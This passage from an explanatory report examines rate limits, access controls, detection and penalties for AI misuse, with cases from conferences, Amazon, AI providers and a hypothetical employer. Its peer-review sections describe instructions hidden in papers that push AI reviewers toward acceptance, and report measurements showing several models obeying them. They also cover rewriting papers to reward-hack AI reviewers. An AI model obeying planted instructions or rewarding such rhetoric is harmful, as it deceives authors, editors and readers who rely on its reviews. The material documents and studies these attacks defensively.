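Universities also disagree about when the year starts. Ohio State University told its staff that the cap would apply to each calendar year from January 2026. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* counts by review rounds, so applications due from 25 September 2025 to 7 May 2026 all fall in the same year. An investigator who sent four applications in October and four the following March would be within the limit at Ohio State but two over it at UCSF. The UCSF guidance makes investigators responsible for keeping their own count.

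Research conferences have a similar problem when they limit the number of papers per author. Suppose the limit is six, and a professor has written eight papers, each with a different student. If the conference rejects two of them, the professor still has six under review, but two students may have lost their only paper. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) points out that a student might need that paper for a job application or a thesis, while the professor may barely notice the loss. The paper also proves that with more than three authors, a conference can't enforce such a limit without harming some who did nothing wrong. Warning authors before the deadline would at least let the professor and the students decide which papers to withdraw.

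### A price per paper

Under the *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) charged $100 for each paper submitted to its 2026 meeting, held jointly with its European counterpart, ECAI. A paper was exempt if none of its authors appeared on any other submission. The organisers promised to spend the money on supporting reviewers, which goes some way towards making submitters pay for the reviewing their papers require.

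Because of the waiver, a second paper costs more than a third. A researcher who submits one paper alone pays nothing. Submitting another makes both papers liable for the fee, so the second adds $200, while a third adds $100. A student with one paper also loses the waiver if their supervisor submits another paper.

The fee matters much more to someone who mass-produces papers than to someone who writes one carefully. If a careful paper has a 14 percent chance of acceptance, close to the 2026 average, the fee comes to about $700 per accepted paper, which is small compared with months of salary. If a generated paper has a 1 percent chance, the fee comes to $10,000 per accepted paper.

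An ordinary fee also works when people have several accounts, because 50 papers cost $5,000 regardless of how many names they are submitted under. IJCAI's waiver weakens this protection because 50 papers under 50 invented names would cost nothing. IJCAI requires authors of accepted papers to attend in person, so an invented author would struggle to benefit, but reviewers would already have spent time on the paper.

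It isn't clear whether the fee reduced submissions. myhuiban's *Conference Information*, a listing of academic conferences, gives 5,651 submissions to IJCAI for 2024 and 5,404 for 2025. GI's *IJCAI 2026* (2026), the German Informatics Society's report from the conference, gives 6,342 full submissions for 2026. The programme chair, Diego Calvanese, credited limits on submissions, including the fee policy, with helping to maintain the quality of reviewing.

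The 2026 total is 17 percent higher than the 2025 total, but the two may not cover the same parts of the conference. The 2026 total includes journal papers and demonstrations, which were exempt from the fee, and the joint event probably attracted authors who would otherwise have submitted to ECAI alone. IJCAI also limited the number of papers per author, so even a clear fall in the total would not have shown that the fee worked. The number of papers per author before and after the change would be a better test.

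The main objection to the fee is fairness. Zachariah (2025), in *The Price of Peer Review?*, argues that $100 may be minor for an American research grant but is a significant sum in India or for a laboratory in a poorer country. For a similar reason, a supporter of the fee, who thought it could deter papers written entirely by AI, wanted the amount to vary by country (*AI-generated conference submissions*, a post to a computer science mailing list). The conference would then need a rule for papers with authors in several countries, because otherwise a team could add a co-author from a country with a lower fee to pay less.

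### Amazon's daily limit

In September 2023, Amazon limited authors on Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to three new books a day. People had been using AI to produce books for sale there, although Amazon said it had not seen a spike in the number published. It expected the limit to affect very few publishers and let them ask for an exception.

A limit of three books a day allows 1,095 a year, far more than anyone could write unaided. It can stop someone from uploading hundreds of generated books in an afternoon, but it leaves room for a large business built on them. A small publisher with 60 old titles to put on sale has to wait 20 days or ask for an exception.

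A token bucket would fit this case better. If each account could publish 60 books at once and then one a week, the small publisher could upload its whole list on the first day. No account could publish more than 112 books in its first year, about a tenth of what the daily limit allows. Someone with ten accounts could still publish 1,120 in that time.

Amazon does not appear to have released figures that would show what the limit achieved. A count of new books would not be enough, because the same number could come from more accounts. It would also help to know how many accounts reached three books a day before the change, and whether their owners opened new accounts afterwards.

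### Limits on using a model

AI providers limit use mainly because each request takes computing power. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, in addition to limits that reset every five hours. It said some people were running its programming tool, Claude Code, around the clock, and that others were sharing accounts or reselling access. Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

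A usage limit that resets every five hours does little to separate heavy users from ordinary ones. Someone who uses up the allowance twice each working day goes through ten allowances a week, while a program that runs nonstop can use about 33. A weekly limit of 15 allowances would not affect the person but would cut the program's use by more than half.

Subscribers with an unusually busy week are the most likely to suffer, as they may lose access just before a deadline. Selling them extra use would solve this for those who can afford it. Anthropic forecast that the limits would affect 5 percent of subscribers, but this isn't evidence of how much use the limits prevented.

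Limits like these offer little protection to the people who receive AI-written material. The curl project was struggling with about 30 security reports a month. One subscriber to an AI service could produce that many without coming near a limit designed to save computing power. Someone who does reach the limit can switch to another provider or run a free model on their own computer. The organisation that receives the material usually has to set its own limit.

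### Choosing limits for the employer

The hypothetical employer could accept only one application per person for each job. Scores as inconsistent as those in Privacy International's tests would tempt people to reapply until they got a lucky one, and this limit would stop them. Suppose a borderline applicant has a 30 percent chance of passing each time, and the scores vary independently. Three attempts would raise the chance of passing at least once to 66 percent, and ten to 97 percent.

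Applicants sometimes upload the wrong file, so the employer should let them replace a CV before the deadline and score only the last version. Applicants should not see a score before the deadline, or they could use the replacements to test which changes raise the score.

A per-person limit won't help if 20,000 people each apply once. A fee might reduce the number of applications, but it would shut out people who need work but can't afford it. Charging applicants would also make the employer look like the fraudsters on its own list.

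The employer can limit its staff too. If recruiters can rerun the ranking only twice for each job, a recruiter will find it harder to keep rewording the description until a friend reaches the top 500. A recruiter with a good reason for a third rerun could ask a colleague to approve it.

After launch, several patterns would suggest that the employer had set a limit badly.

| What the employer sees | Likely explanation |
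|---|---|
| Many ordinary users stop exactly at the limit | The limit is too low for honest use |
| New accounts increase soon after the limit starts | Heavy users are splitting their submissions |
| The total keeps rising, but few people reach the limit | Many people are each sending a little more, or more people are applying |
| Submissions surge whenever the limit resets | People are waiting for a new allowance, and a steady refill would spread the work |
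| Most requests for exceptions come from one group | That group has a legitimate need the employer overlooked |

No rate limit would stop the manager who asks the model which applicants seem to be pregnant, because that takes only one request. The employer has to control who can ask that question.

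## Access controls

An access control is a rule on who may use a system or one of its functions, and the checks that enforce it.

### Five levels of access

| Level | Cost to honest users | Misuse it stops | Misuse it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | Almost none | Very little, since a banned user can open another account | Anything the system itself doesn't refuse |
| Verified identity | A few minutes and some privacy; people without the right documents lose access | Casual misuse by people who fear exposure, and mass accounts under invented names | Misuse under a real, stolen or borrowed identity |
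| Functions reserved for approved users | An application, a wait and some wrongful refusals | Strangers' use of the riskiest functions | Misuse by approved users or by anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Release to selected partners | Almost everyone goes without | Most misuse by outsiders | Misuse by the partners' staff, and leaks |
| No release | Everyone goes without | All authorised outside use | Theft, misuse by the developer's own staff, and misuse of rival systems |

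A provider can apply different levels of access control to different functions, and it can relax them later. OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August 2026 after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra. According to an OpenAI help page, ordinary users get the model with standard safeguards, while some approved organisations get a version that refuses less.

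### Verified access for cybersecurity

Security staff often have to do the same things as criminals. To find out whether a flaw is dangerous, someone may need to write code that exploits it, and the request looks much the same whether they own the network or plan to break into it. Providers block many such requests, and Axios reports that defenders have often been refused. OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some of these blocks for people who can prove who they are and what they do.

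Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
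| Main checks | Identity, type of work, account security | Also evidence of professional security testing | Also authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised credential, such as credit for finding a recently published flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work.

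Some of these checks are stronger than others. Anthropic can look up a certificate in a public register, but it relies on an organisation's own word that it runs background checks on staff. It also requires most members to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, which is a drawback for a company testing its own unfixed flaws.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for individuals and organisations and a Red tier that only organisations can apply for. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

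| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 percent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 percent |

Blue approval makes almost no difference here. It removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses. An independent researcher who passes every check for Blue is still blocked on 98 of every 100 such requests. Blue should help more with routine defensive work, which this test didn't cover.

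These figures measure whether the model answers, not how well OpenAI vets the people who use it. OpenAI has also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, which suggests that defenders could gain a lot from the model. But OpenAI did that work itself, so it isn't evidence about the vetting either.

Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejected or how many approved users later misused their access. OpenAI concedes on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

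Approval also makes an account worth stealing. Individual members of OpenAI's programme must therefore log in with a hardware-backed passkey as well as pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A stolen password doesn't give access without the device.

### Copying through fake accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

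In a later, larger case, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (蕃新聞, 2026). That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a programmer could easily send in an ordinary morning.

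If the copying was spread evenly across the accounts, a daily limit of 50 exchanges per account would not have reduced it. To halve the copying, Anthropic would have had to lower the limit to 13, which would have driven away paying customers. The copiers could then have made up the difference by opening another 25,000 accounts.

Identity checks would have made each account more expensive. If a false identity cost $20, 25,000 of them would cost $500,000, or less than two cents per exchange. A large company might well pay that, though it would also have to organise them all without leaving traces.

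The copying stood out when Anthropic looked at many accounts together, because the volume, structure and focus of the requests differed from normal use. But a provider can only compare the accounts it can see. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that copiers spread their work across several providers to avoid detection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now work together to detect such campaigns through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

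Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts. The agencies' advisory names six Chinese companies, which supports the general claim. But these disclosures don't show how much the copying has contributed to China's AI industry as a whole (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

Some of the accused companies also have legal access. 蕃新聞 cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google provide AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which US export rules allow. Stricter checks for fake accounts would not affect customers with real accounts.

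### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first, citing security concerns. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
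|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners can use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved each of the 20 or so companies. OpenAI went along with the request but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

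The limited release lasted 13 days, which gave experts at the Commerce Department time to test the model. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) suggests that the talks also affected the product. Nobody has shown whether the delay prevented any attacks.

Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June order asks companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the public launch, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

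In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the system is voluntary in name only. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, government action had led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). OpenAI would have had this in mind when the White House called.

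An analysis in Just Security, a website on law and policy, concluded that the government could not lawfully impose such a permit unless an existing or new law authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This supports the White House's account of the law, but a company could still lose weeks of sales while a court decides.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. No licensing law required OpenAI to wait, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused, so for those two weeks the arrangement worked much like a licence. Unlike most licences, it had no published criteria. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration.

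The government finished its framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing tests of hacking ability could help both attackers and companies trying to pass the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review. Developers would then at least know whether the process applied to them.

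### When a free model can do the same

Restricting a model achieves less when people can get a comparable one elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't check who is using a copy, see what they ask or take it back.

Access controls on other models may still be worthwhile, because they can make misuse slower and more expensive. The misuser will choose the cheapest option left. If C is the cost of an attack with open access to the restricted model, E the cost if the attacker gets round the control, and A the cost with the best alternative, the control adds

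min(E, A) − C

to the attacker's costs, provided that both E and A are at least as large as C.

A hypothetical attack would cost a criminal $1,000 to prepare with open access to a strong model. The criminal could prepare the same attack with a weaker open-weight model, but only by paying for a lot of expert help.

| | Getting round the control (E) | Using the open-weight model (A) | Cost the control adds |
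|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $4,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| After stricter identity checks | $8,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| After open-weight models improve | $8,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

At launch, the control deters a criminal who expects to make $3,000 from the attack, but not one who expects $50,000. Stricter checks deter more people. Once open-weight models improve, though, a criminal no longer needs the restricted model, so the strictness of the checks stops mattering. Honest users still have to go through the checks, so the provider should consider relaxing them.

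Delaying wider access to a model helps only if someone uses the extra time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company first gave its Mythos models to a small group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. If those organisations had 600 serious flaws to fix and could fix 60 a month, a six-month lead would let them fix 360.

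The lead may be much shorter than that. In July, within a month of GPT-5.6's limited release, Quartz (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was approaching GPT-5.6's performance and had beaten it on at least one independent test. Even a rival model with secret weights can weaken an access control if its developer checks users less carefully.

A model can match GPT-5.6 overall and still be worse at breaking into computers, so general test results aren't enough to judge how useful an access control still is. Assessors should compare the models on the specific misuse the control is meant to prevent, and repeat the comparison whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.

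### Who gets shut out

Credential checks favour people already backed by an institution. The partners named in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) include Accenture, IBM, Cisco and PwC. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's two upper tiers. Yet independent researchers also find serious flaws, and some do so unpaid.

Honest people can also fail a check for no clear reason. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, is by a security researcher at a large company who applied as an individual to do personal research. OpenAI's programme refused the researcher even though the identity check had succeeded, and support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic's programme had accepted the researcher instantly. One complaint can't show how common this is, but any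 large vetting scheme will make such mistakes and needs someone who can correct them.

Providers reply that most people don't need the restricted functions, and that individuals can still apply for the lower tiers. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

They also reply that people can benefit from a powerful model without using it directly. Anthropic's partners are building Claude Mythos 5 into security products that run it for a fixed task, such as suggesting fixes for a customer's code. The customer receives the fixes but can't ask the model for anything else. OpenAI's partners likewise keep control of the model while they work for their customers.

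This works well for a small hospital that wants its software fixed, though the hospital will have to pay one of the large firms. It is less useful to a researcher with an unusual idea, who can't try it with a product built for one task. Providers could offer such researchers a narrow form of advanced access based on their past work. Anthropic already accepts credit for a recently published flaw as evidence when a firm applies for Red Team Access, and an individual can earn the same credit.

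### Access at the invented employer

Anthropic advises organisations in its programme to give each team only the access it needs and to give everyone else none. The employer can start from the same rule.

| Function | Who may use it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| See applicants' scores | Recruiters | Only for the jobs they handle |
| Rerun the ranking | Recruiters | Twice per job, then a colleague must approve |
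| Change the job description or cut-off after applications open | The head of recruitment or a deputy | A second person agrees, and they record the reason |
| Test the screener without a limit | One named tester | Only on old CVs, with the names removed |
| Ask the model any question about applicants | Nobody | Staff choose from a fixed list of questions about the job |

The last row deals with the manager who wants to know which applicants seem to be pregnant. No honest recruiter needs that answer, so removing the function is safer than deciding whom to trust with it. However, the fixed list makes a recruiter with a sensible new question, such as who has a forklift licence, wait for someone to add it.

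The manager could still paste CVs into a public chatbot, where the employer's controls don't apply, just as a developer's controls don't apply to other people's copies of an open-weight model. The employer can limit the damage by giving managers access only to the CVs on their own shortlists. A manager with a shortlist of 20 could then search 20 CVs instead of 10,000.

Applicants are the other group who might query the screener repeatedly. If they never see a score, a CV-advice firm that sends in 200 fake applications learns only which ones got an interview. But honest applicants also can't tell whether they narrowly missed. Once the job has closed, the employer could tell rejected applicants which requirements they didn't seem to meet, without giving a score.

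Checking every applicant's identity would make fake applications harder, but at five minutes each it would take 833 hours a year for 10,000 applicants. It would also leave the employer holding thousands of identity documents it doesn't need. Checking only the 500 people invited to interview would take about 42 hours. Some fake applications would still take up interview places, which the employer could then offer to the next people on the list.

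A recruiter who is allowed to rerun the ranking can still use both attempts to help a friend. Permissions that allow an honest correction allow this too, so someone also has to review what approved users have done.

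## Detection and penalties

Rate limits and access controls don't stop all gaming and misuse, so an organisation also has to detect what gets through and decide what to do about the people it catches. Scientific peer review, in which other researchers review a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, is a useful example because both sides adapt. Some reviewers now submit reviews written by an AI model, and some authors tailor their papers to the model.

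### Hidden instructions in papers

In July 2025, the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post work before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) reports 18 such papers, found by searching for typical phrases. The instructions were in white text or microscopic type, which a person wouldn't notice.

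| What the instruction asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| A review following a detailed outline, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention | 3 |

The true number is probably higher, because authors can hide an instruction in the version they send for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

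Some people defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers, since many conferences ban AI reviews. Lin replies that a real trap would not help the author, and might instead tell the model to review a completely different paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected the excuse, pointing out in a 2025 statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that bribing a reviewer is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes.

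*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, September 2025) measured how well the trick works. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers from a 2024 conference, with and without an added line that praised the paper and asked for high scores. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of ratings that favoured acceptance.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
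|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 percent | 100 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 percent | 100 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 percent | 100 percent |
| Mistral Medium | 99 percent | 100 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 percent | 17 percent |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6 percent | 5 percent |

Human reviewers had favoured acceptance in 43 percent of their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium approved nearly everything even without the line, so authors had little to gain from adding it. But both models did obey it, and when Keuper told them to criticise the paper instead, their approvals fell to zero. The two models that ignored the line may have been bad at following instructions in general, since more than half the time they also gave scores that weren't on the review form.

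Hidden text also has to reach the model. ChatGPT read it, but Google's Gemini website did not, apparently because it processed the pages as images. Vulnerability varies a good deal between systems, and these models are now over a year old.

### Rewriting a paper for the model

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hidden prompts. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a program that rewrites a paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and account of earlier work. It may rephrase the methods, but it can't change the data, equations, figures or results. The program edits the paper in response to AI reviews, has the new version reviewed, and keeps it only if the new reviews are more favourable. It repeats this up to eight times.

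| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8 percent |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4 percent |

The average gain was 1.21 points out of 10. In one case, the AI reviewer criticized a paper for using only two datasets. The rewritten paper called them "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer then listed this as a strength. The score rose from 3 to 6, although the datasets were the same.

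Changing how a paper presented its place in the field raised AI reviewers' scores more than polishing its sentences did. Trying to explain away weaknesses was risky, because criticism became harsher in nearly a third of the rounds. Scores levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with obvious gaps in their experiments, so rewriting didn't completely hide those gaps.

The program discards its failures, so these figures show what a persistent author can achieve. An ordinary rewrite would achieve less. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier studies and keeps the rewrites that scored lower. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had a model rewrite papers only once, and AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

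Software can find hidden text by comparing what a person sees with what the machine reads, as the hireEZ detectors do for CVs. This comparison can't detect a rewritten paper, because the person and the machine read the same text. A conference can't easily ban the rewriting either, because an honest author who explains things well might produce the same sentences. Baumann and colleagues note that the rewriting broke no conference's rules at the time.

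The AI score is a weak proxy for the quality of the science, and catching authors who game it won't make it a better one. In Baumann and colleagues' data, AI scores correlated with human scores at only 0.15. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that AI reviewers marked down cautious writing and gave way to confident replies that offered no evidence. A conference that relied on AI reviewers would reward authors for leaving out their doubts.

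Reviewers could examine the code, logs and records of what the programs did, as well as the paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which adding this material raised the accuracy of audits from 55 to 82 percent. Faking this material convincingly also takes more work than rewriting an introduction.

### How ICML caught its reviewers

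Journals and conferences differ widely in their rules on AI. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46 percent banned AI in peer review, 32 percent allowed limited use and 22 percent gave no guidance. The machine learning conference ICLR said it would reject 2026 papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. ICML 2026 lets authors write with AI but rejects papers that contain hidden instructions to reviewers.

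ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it altogether, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The organisers did not assign the ban to anyone who had strongly preferred the other policy. They then checked whether the reviewers under the ban had followed it, according to the official account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

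1. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. In the paper's file, they hid an instruction telling any AI model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They looked for the two phrases in the reviews that came back.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews under the ban at 0.0001.

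*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method and explains why it uses random phrases instead of judging style. A style detector might be wrong about only one reviewer in a thousand, but if that reviewer naturally writes like a chatbot, it will flag them every time. Random phrases avoid this problem because they are unrelated to how anyone writes.

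ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. It deleted those reviews, and it removed 51 people from reviewing because AI had written more than half of their reviews. Authors had to nominate one reviewer for each paper they submitted, and 398 of the people caught were nominated reviewers. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2 percent of all submissions. The other 108 people had not been nominated, so ICML rejected no papers because of them.

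The flagged reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, but the true rate of cheating under the ban must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI use. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, and it mainly caught people who pasted in a model's answer without noticing two odd phrases.

The evidence against the reviewers was therefore very strong. The penalty is easier to criticise, because it also punished co-authors who had broken no rule. ICML had warned reviewers that they could lose their own papers, and without that threat they might have had little to fear. Deleting reviews also left some papers needing new reviewers at short notice.

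NeurIPS, a third large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, found the hidden text in a paper, blamed its authors and rejected it. He withdrew the rejection after finding the same thing in a second paper. A trap for reviewers can therefore hurt innocent authors, and using random phrases does not prevent this. The organisers told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the papers, but that didn't help authors whose reviewers never asked.

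### Rejecting papers on a detector's word

NeurIPS also has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 it required people to write these papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. To enforce this, NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into passages and checks each one for AI writing. The organisers rejected 178 of 969 papers and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

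The results depended heavily on passage length. Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2 percent of the papers when the passages were 250 to 350 words long, but in only 2.2 percent when they were about 100 words long. The organisers used the shorter passages to reduce the risk of overstating AI use.

The organisers also checked for false alarms on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release. None had even half of its passages flagged. But authors who write a paper themselves and have AI polish it are at most risk of a false accusation, and none of the 2022 authors could have used ChatGPT for that. The organisers tested polishing on only ten short samples.

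Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and had AI models polish them or write new ones.

| Reviews | Labelled AI-written by Pangram | Labelled AI-written by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0 percent | 1 percent |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.1 percent | 3.4 percent |
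| Written entirely by AI | 98.3 percent | 95.8 percent |

NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If all reviewers had written their own reviews and used AI only to polish them, a 3 percent error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

Saha and colleagues point out that this doesn't discredit the rejections of position papers. A review usually fits in one passage, but a paper contains many, and chance errors are unlikely to affect most of them. However, the errors may not be independent, because an author's style could trigger the detector throughout a paper.

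This matters for 79 of the 178 rejections. In those cases Pangram flagged at least 80 percent of the text, and the organisers also relied on supporting evidence, such as the rejection of another paper by one of the authors. If Pangram wrongly flags one paper because of an author's natural style, it will probably wrongly flag the other too, and the second error will look like confirmation of the first.

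To appeal, those who submitted the other 123 papers had to supply an online version history showing the paper before and after they used AI. Someone who wrote honestly but kept no drafts would struggle to do this. NeurIPS argues that authors who use AI heavily should have to document it, because otherwise reviewers have to do the checking. That is fair to people who did use AI heavily, but not to someone the detector flagged by mistake.

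### How detectors change writing

People also adapt to detectors. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) model how writers decide how much of the work to give to AI and how much to edit the result to avoid suspicion. They find that a detector can lead some writers to use AI more.

Suppose a detector looks for stock phrases. A writer's own prose contains a few, enough to be flagged, and an AI draft contains many more. The AI draft has slightly better arguments. The figures below are invented.

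| | Own draft | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the arguments | 60 | 65 |
| Harm done by stock phrases | 5 | 15 |
| Effort needed to remove them | 12 | 16 |
| Result without a detector, phrases left in | 55 | 50 |
| Result with a detector, phrases removed | 48 | 49 |

Adding a detector makes the writer switch to AI. Without it, they do better with their own draft and have no reason to take the time to remove the phrases. Once it is in place, they have to remove the phrases from either draft, so the AI draft loses its main disadvantage. A harsher penalty makes no difference, because nobody detects the edited version.

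A detector can also make writing worse. Someone with weak ideas might give up useful AI help to avoid being flagged. If people treat polished prose as a sign of AI, writers have a reason to make theirs rougher. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to an online tool that adds typos.

Detectors reduce the signs of AI use that they look for. In computer science abstracts on arXiv, many style words became much more common after ChatGPT's release, then became less common. Writers may have started avoiding words that sound like AI, though newer models may also use them less. Either way, a decline in these words doesn't prove that people are using AI less.

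The model shows that such writers can exist but doesn't estimate how many there are, and it assumes they know exactly what the detector will flag. Wang, Li and colleagues found little direct evidence of how authors and reviewers change their behaviour after a conference adopts a detector. Trying to avoid being flagged can also backfire. When Saha and colleagues used software to make AI-polished reviews sound more human, the detectors tended to label them as AI-written more often.

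### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters someone when

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from getting away with it

The loss includes the gain the person forfeits. In the earlier hiring example, applicants who were caught lost an interview worth $100 and another $50, and catching half of them did not deter everyone. If the employer catches only one in ten, the total loss has to exceed $1,000 to deter them.

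An organisation with a weak detector is therefore tempted to punish harshly. ICML's penalty was large compared with what reviewers could gain. If a review takes five hours and a paper takes 500, even a 1 percent chance of losing the paper cancels out the time saved. Yet 506 people broke the rule. Perhaps they hadn't heard about the hidden phrases, or didn't believe ICML would act.

False accusations weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. Someone who is likely to be punished anyway has less reason to stay honest.

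### Wrongful penalties at the invented employer

Suppose the employer bans applicants from reapplying for five years if its detector flags them. As before, 1 percent of its 10,000 applicants game their CVs, and the detector catches 80 percent of those who do. This time, it also wrongly flags 2 percent of honest applicants.

| | Guilty applicants banned | Honest applicants banned | Share of bans that are wrong |
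|---|---|---|---|
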